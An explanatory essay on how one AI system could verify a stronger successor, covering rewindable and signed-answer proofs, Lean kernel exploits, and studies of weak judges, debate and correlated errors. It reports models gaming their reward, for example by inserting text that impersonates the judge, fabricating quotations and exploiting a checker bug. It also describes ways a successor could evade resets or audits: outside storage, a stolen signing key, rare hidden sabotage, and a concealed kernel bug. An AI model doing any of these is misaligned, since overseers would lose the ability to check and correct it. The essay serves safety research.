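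| Views | Verifier's queries to the classifier | Time to run the program directly | Verifier's time, relative to that | Prover's time, relative to that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| 2²⁰ (about 1 million) | 76 | 0.24 milliseconds | 4× | 65× |
| 2²⁴ (about 17 million) | 78 | 3.8 milliseconds | 0.39× | 59× |
| 2²⁶ (about 67 million) | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12× | 59× |

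The verifier made between 74 and 80 queries across all sizes. Checking became faster than running the program at about seven million views. This comparison puts the protocol at a disadvantage, because the researchers had computed the classifier's answers in advance, so running the program meant little more than looking them up. If a judge needed minutes per question, checking would become faster at far smaller program sizes.

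The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but it provides little evidence about whether real oversight tasks suit it. The researchers chose the first 50 images for which the 256-view program accepted the right digit and tolerated errors in at least an eighth of the answers. They point out that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority like this one from about as many random views, without a prover. They also did not count the computation needed to save and restore the prover, although the protocol restores it before every query and a large model's state would have to be copied each time.

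The honest prover in the theorem can query the same oracle as the verifier. A real successor would probably predict a human judge's answers instead. If its predictions were right 99% of the time, it would get all 77 sampled answers right in 46% of runs, and the verifier would reject it in the others. A practical version would have to allow a few mismatches and ask more questions to compensate.

The proof is no longer sound if the prover has any storage that the verifier doesn't reset. A successor that can write to an outside file or website could save a note about each question and read its notes after every reset. The saved state also has to include the prover's source of random numbers. These conditions are easy to meet for a chat model with no tools, whose only memory is the text in its context. They are much harder to guarantee for an agent that works on the internet, and impossible to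 guarantee if the successor administers the computers that are supposed to reset it.

### Signed answers

With a digital signature, the judge uses a secret key to sign each question together with its answer, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but nobody without the secret key can sign a new answer.

In the protocol of Chiesa and colleagues, the prover asks the judge all of the program's questions and keeps the signed answers. It then gives a succinct argument that it holds a record of a valid run with the claimed result, in which every answer has a valid signature. The verifier needs only the public key and doesn't query the judge. The program doesn't have to be robust. For example, if the claim is that an even number of clauses are acceptable, one false answer would change the result, but the prover can't lie about a clause without a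 signature on a false answer.

This method doesn't save the judge any work, because a prover can't sign its own predictions and the judge therefore has to answer all 1,000 questions. It makes more sense when many verifiers rely on the same answers, or when answers take little work to get, as with a database or a model running on trusted hardware.

Everyone has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to protect the secret key. A successor that stole the key could certify anything. The argument also relies on a secure hash function.

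Chiesa and colleagues developed the protocol for privacy. Suppose a drug company wants to prove that it has a molecule that passes m laboratory tests, without revealing the molecule. They prove that no protocol can do this for every oracle, even if the verifier may take much longer than the original computation. Their argument, in terms of molecules, runs as follows:

1. Imagine 2ᵐ possible molecules whose test results are all independent coin flips. With a probability of about 37%, none of them passes every test.
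2. In that case, a cheat can pick a molecule at random, pretend that it passed, and run the honest prover's program on the false results.
3. Unless the verifier asks the laboratory about that very molecule, it sees exactly what it would see if the molecule had passed.
4. A sound verifier must therefore usually ask about the molecule in question, which it can do only if it has learned what the molecule is.

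The result also applies to debate, since the opponent and the verifier together can act as the verifier in this argument. Signatures avoid the problem because the verifier can check that a test result is genuine without requesting the test. The signer still sees every question, so the prover has to trust the signer to keep the questions private.

### Comparison with debate

Each method that does without an honest opponent gives up something else:

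| Method | Assumption | Cost to the verifier | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | One of two provers argues for the truth and can predict the judge | Ideally a fixed number of questions | Provers that cooperate, or a flaw that neither can locate |
| Proofs for robust computations | A fraction ε of wrong answers can't change the result | About 1/ε questions for each round, and a lot of computing unless the verifier relies on a hash function | A result that depends on a few answers |
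| Rewindable proofs | The same, and the verifier controls the prover's machine | About 1/ε questions and little computing | A result that depends on a few answers, or storage that the verifier doesn't reset |
| Signed answers | A trustworthy signer and a secure hash function | No questions, but the judge must answer all of the prover's | A stolen key, a dishonest signer or a broken hash function |

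Resetting looks like the most attractive of the four for a predecessor that suspects its successor, because it relies on a physical fact that developers can check by inspecting their computers, rather than on a second AI system's motives or unproven cryptography. But it still needs a robust result.

### Whether a verdict on goals is robust

In all of these methods, the verifier has a program that it could run itself, given enough time and access to the judge. The program specifies which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where the verifier has no description of the computation, as when people train an AI to do something they can't do themselves. Finding out whether a successor AI has the intended goals is currently one such task.

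Developers could write a program for a narrower task, such as an audit that runs the successor on a million situations and asks a judge whether each response is acceptable. The successor's weights are fixed, so producing the responses is ordinary computation, and one proof could cover both the responses and the verdicts. Whether the proof can be checked with little computation then depends on the rule for passing the audit.

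If the successor passes only when all million responses are acceptable, a single bad response changes the result. The audit then can't allow any wrong answers, so the sampling formula gives a number of checks larger than the number of responses, and the verifier might as well have the judge check every response.

Suppose instead that the successor passes if at least 99% of its responses are acceptable. To pass, a successor with fewer than 98% would have to hide over 10,000 bad responses, and 2,828 questions would almost certainly expose it. But a successor that sabotages one task in 10,000 passes this audit without lying, and that task might be the training of the next model. A robust result takes few questions to check because rare cases can't change it, but a hidden aim may appear only in rare cases.

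Some bad dispositions show up often enough for these methods to work well. If a successor misled its users in a third of its replies, any claim that it was nearly always honest would be false by a wide margin, and 77 questions would be plenty.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against honest mistakes, but not against a prover that chooses where to lie. If five people judge each of the million responses, the prover can hide one bad response by falsifying three of the five million answers. A random check is then less likely to find a lie than if one person judged each response, when the prover would have to falsify one answer in a million. Redundancy would help if hiding one act of sabotage forced the prover to falsify a large share of all the answers,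 in the way that a probabilistically checkable proof spreads a single error across many places, but nobody knows how to encode human judgments like that.

Signed answers would work even for the strict audit, because a successor couldn't hide one bad response out of a million without a false signature. But the judge would have to give a million verdicts. That is probably too many for people, so the judge would be another AI system, and its signature would prove only that it had found a response acceptable.

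## Machine-checked mathematics: a small checker and much stronger provers

Mathematicians already use a simple program, the kernel of the Lean proof assistant, to check proofs by far more capable AI systems. A proof assistant is software for writing mathematics in a formal language, with every step spelled out so that a computer can check it. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013. Its kernel is small, has no mathematical insight, and applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. The kernel is the verifier, the formal proof is the certificate, and the formal statement of the theorem is the specification.

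### What the kernel does

Lean treats a statement as a description of the kind of object that would prove it. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair whose first part proves P and whose second part proves Q. A proof of "if P and Q, then Q and P" is a short program that takes such a pair and swaps its parts. The kernel computes what kind of object the program returns and compares that with the statement. It would reject a program that returned the parts in their original order. A proof that every whole number has some property is a program that turns any number n into a proof that n has it, so the kernel covers infinitely many cases by checking one finite program.

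People and AI models rarely write these programs by hand. They usually call tactics, helper programs that search for a proof and assemble it. Mistakes in a tactic do no harm, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. In *Lean*, notes from an MIT lecture, Freer and Subramanian (2026) present this split between a small trusted kernel and untrusted proofs as a natural fit for mathematics done with AI. The kernel also checks every step and uses no cryptography, so discoveries like the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis don't weaken it.

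The rules could be inconsistent, but mathematicians already accept nearly the same risk. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) recall in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory remains consistent after adding the assumption that there are infinitely many infinite sets of a certain enormous size. They also prove that the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers are provable in both systems.

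In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents took 11 days and the proof runs to 13 million lines. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts the earlier formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing at about 500,000 lines and 20 years of human work. The Fermat proof uses 29,511 intermediate theorems. People wrote only one line of the Lean code, the statement of the goal, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

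Nobody has to read the 13 million lines to trust the theorem. Rechecking finished proofs is also fast. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines, and de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one of the newer kernels checks all of it in about 100 seconds. Compiling a huge project from source can take much more computing power and memory. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London whom Anthropic asked to examine the Fermat proof, ran out of memory on his own machine and had to borrow one with 96 processor cores.

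### False proofs that passed

Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. For these it recommends a tool called comparator. A person first writes the intended statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, exports it, rechecks it outside the sandbox, and confirms that the proved statement matches the trusted one.

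Less careful checks are easy to fool. Lean's editor shows blue check marks beside an accepted theorem, and Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, made them appear beside a proof of the theorem only a few lines long. Lean lets a proof run compiled code and use the result without checking it. For one text-handling function, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string where the compiled code gave a non-empty one. Ilunga could therefore prove that two different strings were equal, and any statement follows from such a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault. A command that lists a theorem's assumptions showed the three standard axioms and a fourth, added by the compiled calculation.

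A prover can produce a proof like this without any harmful intent. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe an older bug that let a search command report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. That AI model had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for passing such checks.

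The most serious case in 2026 involved the kernel itself. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

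de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what had gone wrong. Lean's users can define new kinds of data, and a definition can have a parameter that none of the data uses. When such a definition appeared inside another one, the kernel built an auxiliary definition in order to check it. The unused parameter dropped out of the auxiliary version, so the kernel never looked at what the author had put there. By putting a meaningless expression in that position, an author could derive a contradiction. Lean's ordinary interface would have caught the expression, but a submitted program can bypass the interface and send definitions straight to the kernel.

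The disproof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent kernel written by a different person in a different programming language. Nanoda did check the position that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it accept certain expressions that refer to the wrong kind of data. The disproof used one of these expressions. Nanoda's latest version already had a fix. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its author had carried that part over from it.

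With a second kernel, a cheating prover needs two bugs instead of one. This makes cheating harder, but by less than multiplying two small probabilities would suggest, because a prover that can read the code of both kernels can look for a bug in each and combine them. According to Lean's release notes, the July bug could be exploited even through comparator.

An earlier bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, led to Lean's July 22 release. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI examined the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found several more bugs, all of which nanoda caught and the developers fixed. De Moura published a second postmortem, on the wider search for bugs, on August 24.

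### Correct proofs of a different statement

Even a perfect kernel only certifies the statement it is given. Buzzard gives an example in his Xena Project blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove the statement. A mistake that weakens a statement is more dangerous because it makes the proof easier.

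Such mistakes are common in the problem sets used to test AI provers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checks on five of these sets, including their many revised versions, and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, a program could confirm the defect, for example by finding a counterexample. Some defects come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and (2 − 3) + 3 is 3 instead of 2. Other defects make a theorem vacuous, meaning that its assumptions can never all hold. One problem assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of a certain word, but its definition counted 0 as a period of every word, so no positive N met the assumption and any conclusion followed from it.

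*The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a paper with a Lean proof of a result in geometry, calls vacuity the most important failure that successful compilation can't rule out. The proof initially assumed several published results. Its authors therefore had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours trying to prove a theorem that should have been out of reach, or to refute one of the assumptions. The agent didn't prove the theorem, but it found two false assumptions. One faithfully copied a mistake in the literature, and the other was a mistranslation. The authors then replaced assumptions with Lean proofs, one by one.

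The mismatch can also be between a paper and the code published with it. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard suspects that it published whatever formalisations it had finished. But a reader who sees a Lean file beside a paper could easily assume that it does.

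A subtler gap can exist between a written proof and its machine-checked version. On September 8, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) treats the unforced case as a separate question. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean proof and found that some steps differ. In one lemma, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound on a pressure term by a different method.

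Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the paper's own argument is wrong. They argue that the Lean proof is no evidence about that argument, because an AI told to produce code that compiles will keep revising until it does, whether or not the code still follows the paper's reasoning. To test this, they gave ChatGPT a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The false proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which at x = 0 gives −1 instead of 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to Bastounis and colleagues' paper.

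None of this matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a predecessor might want more. If a successor supplied a readable argument for its own safety along with a Lean proof, the predecessor could rely on the statement the kernel had checked, but not on any explanation or intermediate claim in the readable argument.

### When the definitions are long

Checking a statement means checking every definition it uses. For Fermat's Last Theorem that is easy, because the statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers, which experts have long since checked in Mathlib. Comparator confirmed that the theorem Claude proved is the one Mathlib states. Other statements need far more reading:

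| Statement | Lean code it brings in beyond Mathlib | What a reader has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | None | One line |
| The Hodge conjecture (statement only) | Over 10,000 lines | The definitions among those lines |
| The classification of finite simple groups | Over 250,000 lines | About 5,600 lines of definitions |

The theorem in the last row lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom announced a formal proof that uses an AI-written library called Tau Ceti. The list includes 26 exceptional cases, the sporadic groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't yet define. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked Tau Ceti's definitions carefully. He writes that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

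That is stronger evidence than it may seem, because a faulty definition that removed a real group from the list would have made the theorem false and unprovable. But the proof would still have succeeded if a definition had been so loose that it matched every group, because the theorem would then have been trivial.

The amount of formal text is growing quickly. De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion. Most of that text will be proofs, which nobody needs to read, but people will also build new definitions on top of AI-written ones.

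### Repairing the checker, and testing the rest

Since version 4.35.0, announced in October, Lean has come with four additional kernels, and one command rechecks a project with all of them. One of these, con-leche, has a proof that it is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the organisation that develops Lean. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true in a certain interpretation within set theory. A contradiction isn't true in any interpretation, so con-leche can't accept one unless set theory is inconsistent. This rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz disproof.

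The theorem is about con-leche's source code, so a fault in the compiler or in the software that runs it could still let a false proof through. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate the kernel into the programming language Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof would then need the same fault in two unrelated compilers to get through. The argument for trusting con-leche is also somewhat circular, because the official kernel checks the proof that con-leche is consistent.

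Some people doubt that these defences will hold. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max and Thomas describe their $256 bet on whether a false AI-made proof will pass comparator. They agree that Lean's designers did not originally build it as a barrier against malicious agents.

Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any Lean project, especially an AI-written one. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reprints them and applies them to its own 26 Lean files. They differ in who, or what, can answer them:

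| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | Someone reads the statement and its definitions |
| Does the code compile? | Run it, on a large enough machine |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | List the axioms it uses, or run comparator |
| Does it exploit a bug in the official kernel? | Recheck it with other kernels |

Artificial Wasteland is a website written by instances of an AI model. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. AI agents found these overstatements by reading, just as an AI agent found the false assumptions in the geometry paper. Models can clearly help with the first question, but their reading has no soundness guarantee, so a predecessor that relied on it would again be trusting a judgment.

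### A theorem about a successor

Premise 4 is that no false statement can pass the check, and Lean comes closer to meeting it than any other system in wide use. A year of attacks by capable AI models produced real exploits, and each repair made the next exploit harder. When Kumar published his false disproof, the developers fixed the kernel within days, and a false theorem does little damage in that time. The remaining worry is that if a successor found such a bug, it would have reason to keep quiet about it until after the handover.

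Premise 2, that someone can state precisely what is to be checked, has gained much less. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that tools like Lean reduce the human's work to "checking that the formal statement is the theorem we meant". This is manageable in mathematics because mathematicians broadly agree on what a simple group is, and they can test a new definition by proving known facts about it, such as the number of elements in each sporadic group.

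A theorem about a successor might read "for every prompt, the reply of this network is acceptable", but "acceptable" has no agreed definition. Developers could test a proposed definition on clear cases, such as a reply that plainly sabotages an experiment, and use AI models to search for bad replies that it allows. They would still have no known facts to check it against in situations nobody has thought of, where they most need it to be right. A successful proof also wouldn't be reassuring in the way Axiom's was. Mathematicians already believed the classification theorem, so they expected a correct statement of it to have a proof. Nobody knows in advance that a successor is safe, and a definition of "acceptable" that is too weak would make the theorem easier to prove.

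## Experiments in which weaker models judge stronger ones

When nobody can formally define what counts as acceptable, a model checking its successor has to rely on its own judgment or another model's. Researchers have measured how well language models judge answers from stronger models, and how that changes as the capability gap grows.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o. Each model solved problems and checked solutions from all 15 models. The 12 benchmarks contained 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 college-level exam questions and 901 problems that require reasoning about a text. The checker saw the problem and one proposed solution, but no reference answer, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

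Most checkers accepted most of the correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected depended heavily on which model had written them. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, one of the strongest solvers in the study. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the gap doesn't simply reflect strong models failing on harder problems. Case studies suggest that strong models' errors are also harder to spot. Weak models often contradict themselves, while a strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so nothing later looks out of place.

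Replacing a model with a more accurate one can let more errors past a checker if the checker catches a smaller share of the new model's errors. Suppose the old model gets 40 answers in 100 wrong and the new one gets 20 wrong. If the checker rejects 68% of the old model's errors and 17% of the new model's, it misses about 13 errors from the old model and 17 from the new one.

Using a better checker has limited benefit. On hard maths problems, the average of the two success rates (accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones) levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%. When the solver was strong, GPT-4o filtered its answers little better than a 7-billion-parameter model did. These models are all far weaker than current ones, so the exact rates are out of date. But *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes a similar limit in newer judges, which tended to miss solutions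 that reached the right answer by a shortcut when the science problem was beyond their own abilities. Checking each step for errors is a poor way to find these shortcuts, because a numerical search can be free of errors and still skip the analysis that the problem was meant to test.

### Success rates at a fixed gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a Guard and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. They rate players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

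1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard that is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Each model also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two replies. The researchers measured how skill in each game rises with general rating, and used the fitted lines to estimate the Guard's chances against a Houdini whose general rating is 400 points higher:

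| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help a group work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue for opposite ones | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden behaviour in a short program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

In debate, a judge that guesses at random is right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never succeeds in the other games. Debate's apparent lead may therefore partly reflect its higher baseline.

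These estimates already allow for oversight in several steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose that a Guard has a 400-point advantage in some game over a Houdini with the same general rating, and that each extra point of general rating adds one point of skill in the game. A Houdini that is 400 general points ahead cancels the advantage, so direct oversight works half the time. With one intermediate model, each Guard is 200 points ahead in its contest and wins 76% of the time, so both win 58% of the time. A third step lowers this to 56% because it adds another contest that could be lost. Without the Guard's 400-point advantage, direct oversight works 9% of the time and two-step oversight 6%.

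The calculation assumes that once a Guard has won, the model it oversaw can be trusted as the next Guard. But losing to a Guard at Mafia doesn't give that model good goals. The calculation also multiplies the probabilities as if the steps were independent, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other. For example, if every model in the chain has the same blind spot, extra steps won't help with it.

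### Training models to be checkable

Developers can also train the stronger model to give answers that a weaker one can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct, and stronger models, called provers, to write the solutions. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that fooled it. Over repeated rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

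People who had little time to check a solution also became better at judging the helpful prover's work but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The method produced both clearer solutions and more convincing false ones. An earlier model checking its successor would not be told which role the successor was playing.

Training one model to write solutions that are both correct and easy to check can make it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the original solver unchanged and trains a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. The translations became clearer without losing accuracy, though the researchers had not yet tested them on people.

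Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* puts such games into one framework, in which a weak network learns to question one or more stronger networks. The researchers tested several protocols on a small version of the graph isomorphism problem and on checking code with language models. In the classical graph protocol, a dishonest prover provably can't do better than guess. A trained verifier has to learn which questions to ask, and its developers know only how often it caught the provers they trained it against.

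### Debate with real judges

In theory, debate lets a weak judge use the knowledge of a strong critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic (the same model in another role) agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model, the judge, decided whether the answer was right. For comparison, the proposer argued for its answer without a critic. The judge's score, out of 100, gives equal weight to how well it identifies right answers and wrong ones.

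| Task | Debater (problems it solves alone) | Judge (problems it solves alone) | Points gained from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |

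The small differences in the second and third rows could be due to chance. The two pairs with the widest gaps gained a lot, so a wide gap doesn't by itself make debate useless. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from that of general ability. In a sample of its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. In the remaining cases with a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had said. Later rounds of argument added no measurable benefit beyond the critic's first message.

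In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers led about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41% to 58%, while advice from a single model assigned a side made no significant difference. Among AI judges tested without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models had far less room to improve than the people did.

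### When training targets the judge

A judge that does well on ordinary answers may do much worse on answers from a model trained to win its approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answers and was not updated during training. The judge could solve 67% of the test problems itself, and the trained model started slightly below that but soon overtook it.

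Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training almost every answer contained them. Adding a critic mostly prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it, and stayed at that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3% accuracy.

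But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a length limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every debate, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic often made up quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think that, without such limits, debate training with current models will by default teach the players to manipulate the judge.

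Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts on its answers to grade-school maths problems. The model had to answer with its usual reasoning switched off, which kept its accuracy near 20%. Training raised the share of answers it approved from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed the same. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that accepted an answer only if all three agreed still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the most favourable of three runs.

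Telling the judge to recompute the answer barely helped, and it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Making it write down its own answer before using the proposed one cut this to 1.2%. However, this only works if the judge can solve the problem. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems with its reasoning switched on. On harder programming problems, the same rule made a smaller judge less reliable, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method therefore fails on problems that a predecessor can't solve itself, which are the ones for which it needs a stronger successor.

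Even a judge much larger than the model it oversees can be fooled. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter judge at first accepted 16% of the wrong answers from a model one-fifteenth its size. After 100 to 150 steps of training, it accepted 47%. It also approved a solution by a slightly larger model that was correct until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41. Better judges were fooled less, but with only 12 combinations of model and judge, Wang couldn't separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap between judge and model.

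### Panels that make the same mistakes

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a panel of them less reliable than it would be if their mistakes were independent. Three independent judges that each accept 10% of wrong answers would all accept the same one only 0.1% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

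This distorts judgments in both directions. A judge gives credit for a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, and marks down a right answer if it would have got the question wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. A conservative checker with this bias could reject a successor because of the things the successor understood better.

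In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark free-text answers to exam questions. All nine favoured models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

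Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much a panel's agreement is worth. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two replies 91–93% of the time on one benchmark. Their correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. On a second set of comparisons, which concerns how harmful or helpful replies are, their average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. That is closer to the kind of judgment a predecessor would have to make.

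Adding weaker judges to a panel of six frontier models doubled the amount of independent evidence, but the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) tries a method called Weaver, which weights many weak verifiers by their estimated reliability to approximate a strong one. Weighting helps when verifiers fail on different answers, but it can't catch an error that all of them miss. Changing the type of judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and models built specifically for making decisions. Small judges also tend to make the more dangerous kind of mistake, which is accepting wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), this accounted for 60–65% of the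 errors made by the three best small judges.

### Why soundness does not carry over

In the sum-check example, a false count had at most a 4% chance of passing the check, depending on the verifier's random numbers. A second run with new random numbers reduces that chance to about 0.16%. A language model's mistakes, however, depend mainly on the text it is given, so if it wrongly accepts an argument once, it will probably do so again, and other models may too.

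The prover also chooses the text that the judge sees. Zhou showed the effect of this choice without training any model, by having a small model write 16 programs for each problem and picking the one the judge rated highest. With one program per problem, the judge's approval rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points. With 16, the difference was 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. A judge's average error rate on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on answers selected to fool it.

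The theorems about debate don't cover persuasion either. They treat human judgment as an oracle whose answer depends only on the question, whereas the judges in these experiments read arguments designed to change their minds. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* requires the bound on the verifier's error to hold after every possible conversation, because a model's replies can influence which questions come next, but testing a judge on a sample of conversations measures only its average error.

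### Tasks with an answer key

The researchers could measure all these error rates because they already had maths solutions, test cases for code, hidden puzzle grids, or labels from people to check against. Nobody has an equivalent for checking whether a successor has the intended goals, and none of the researchers tried to certify a goal. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on subjective tasks.

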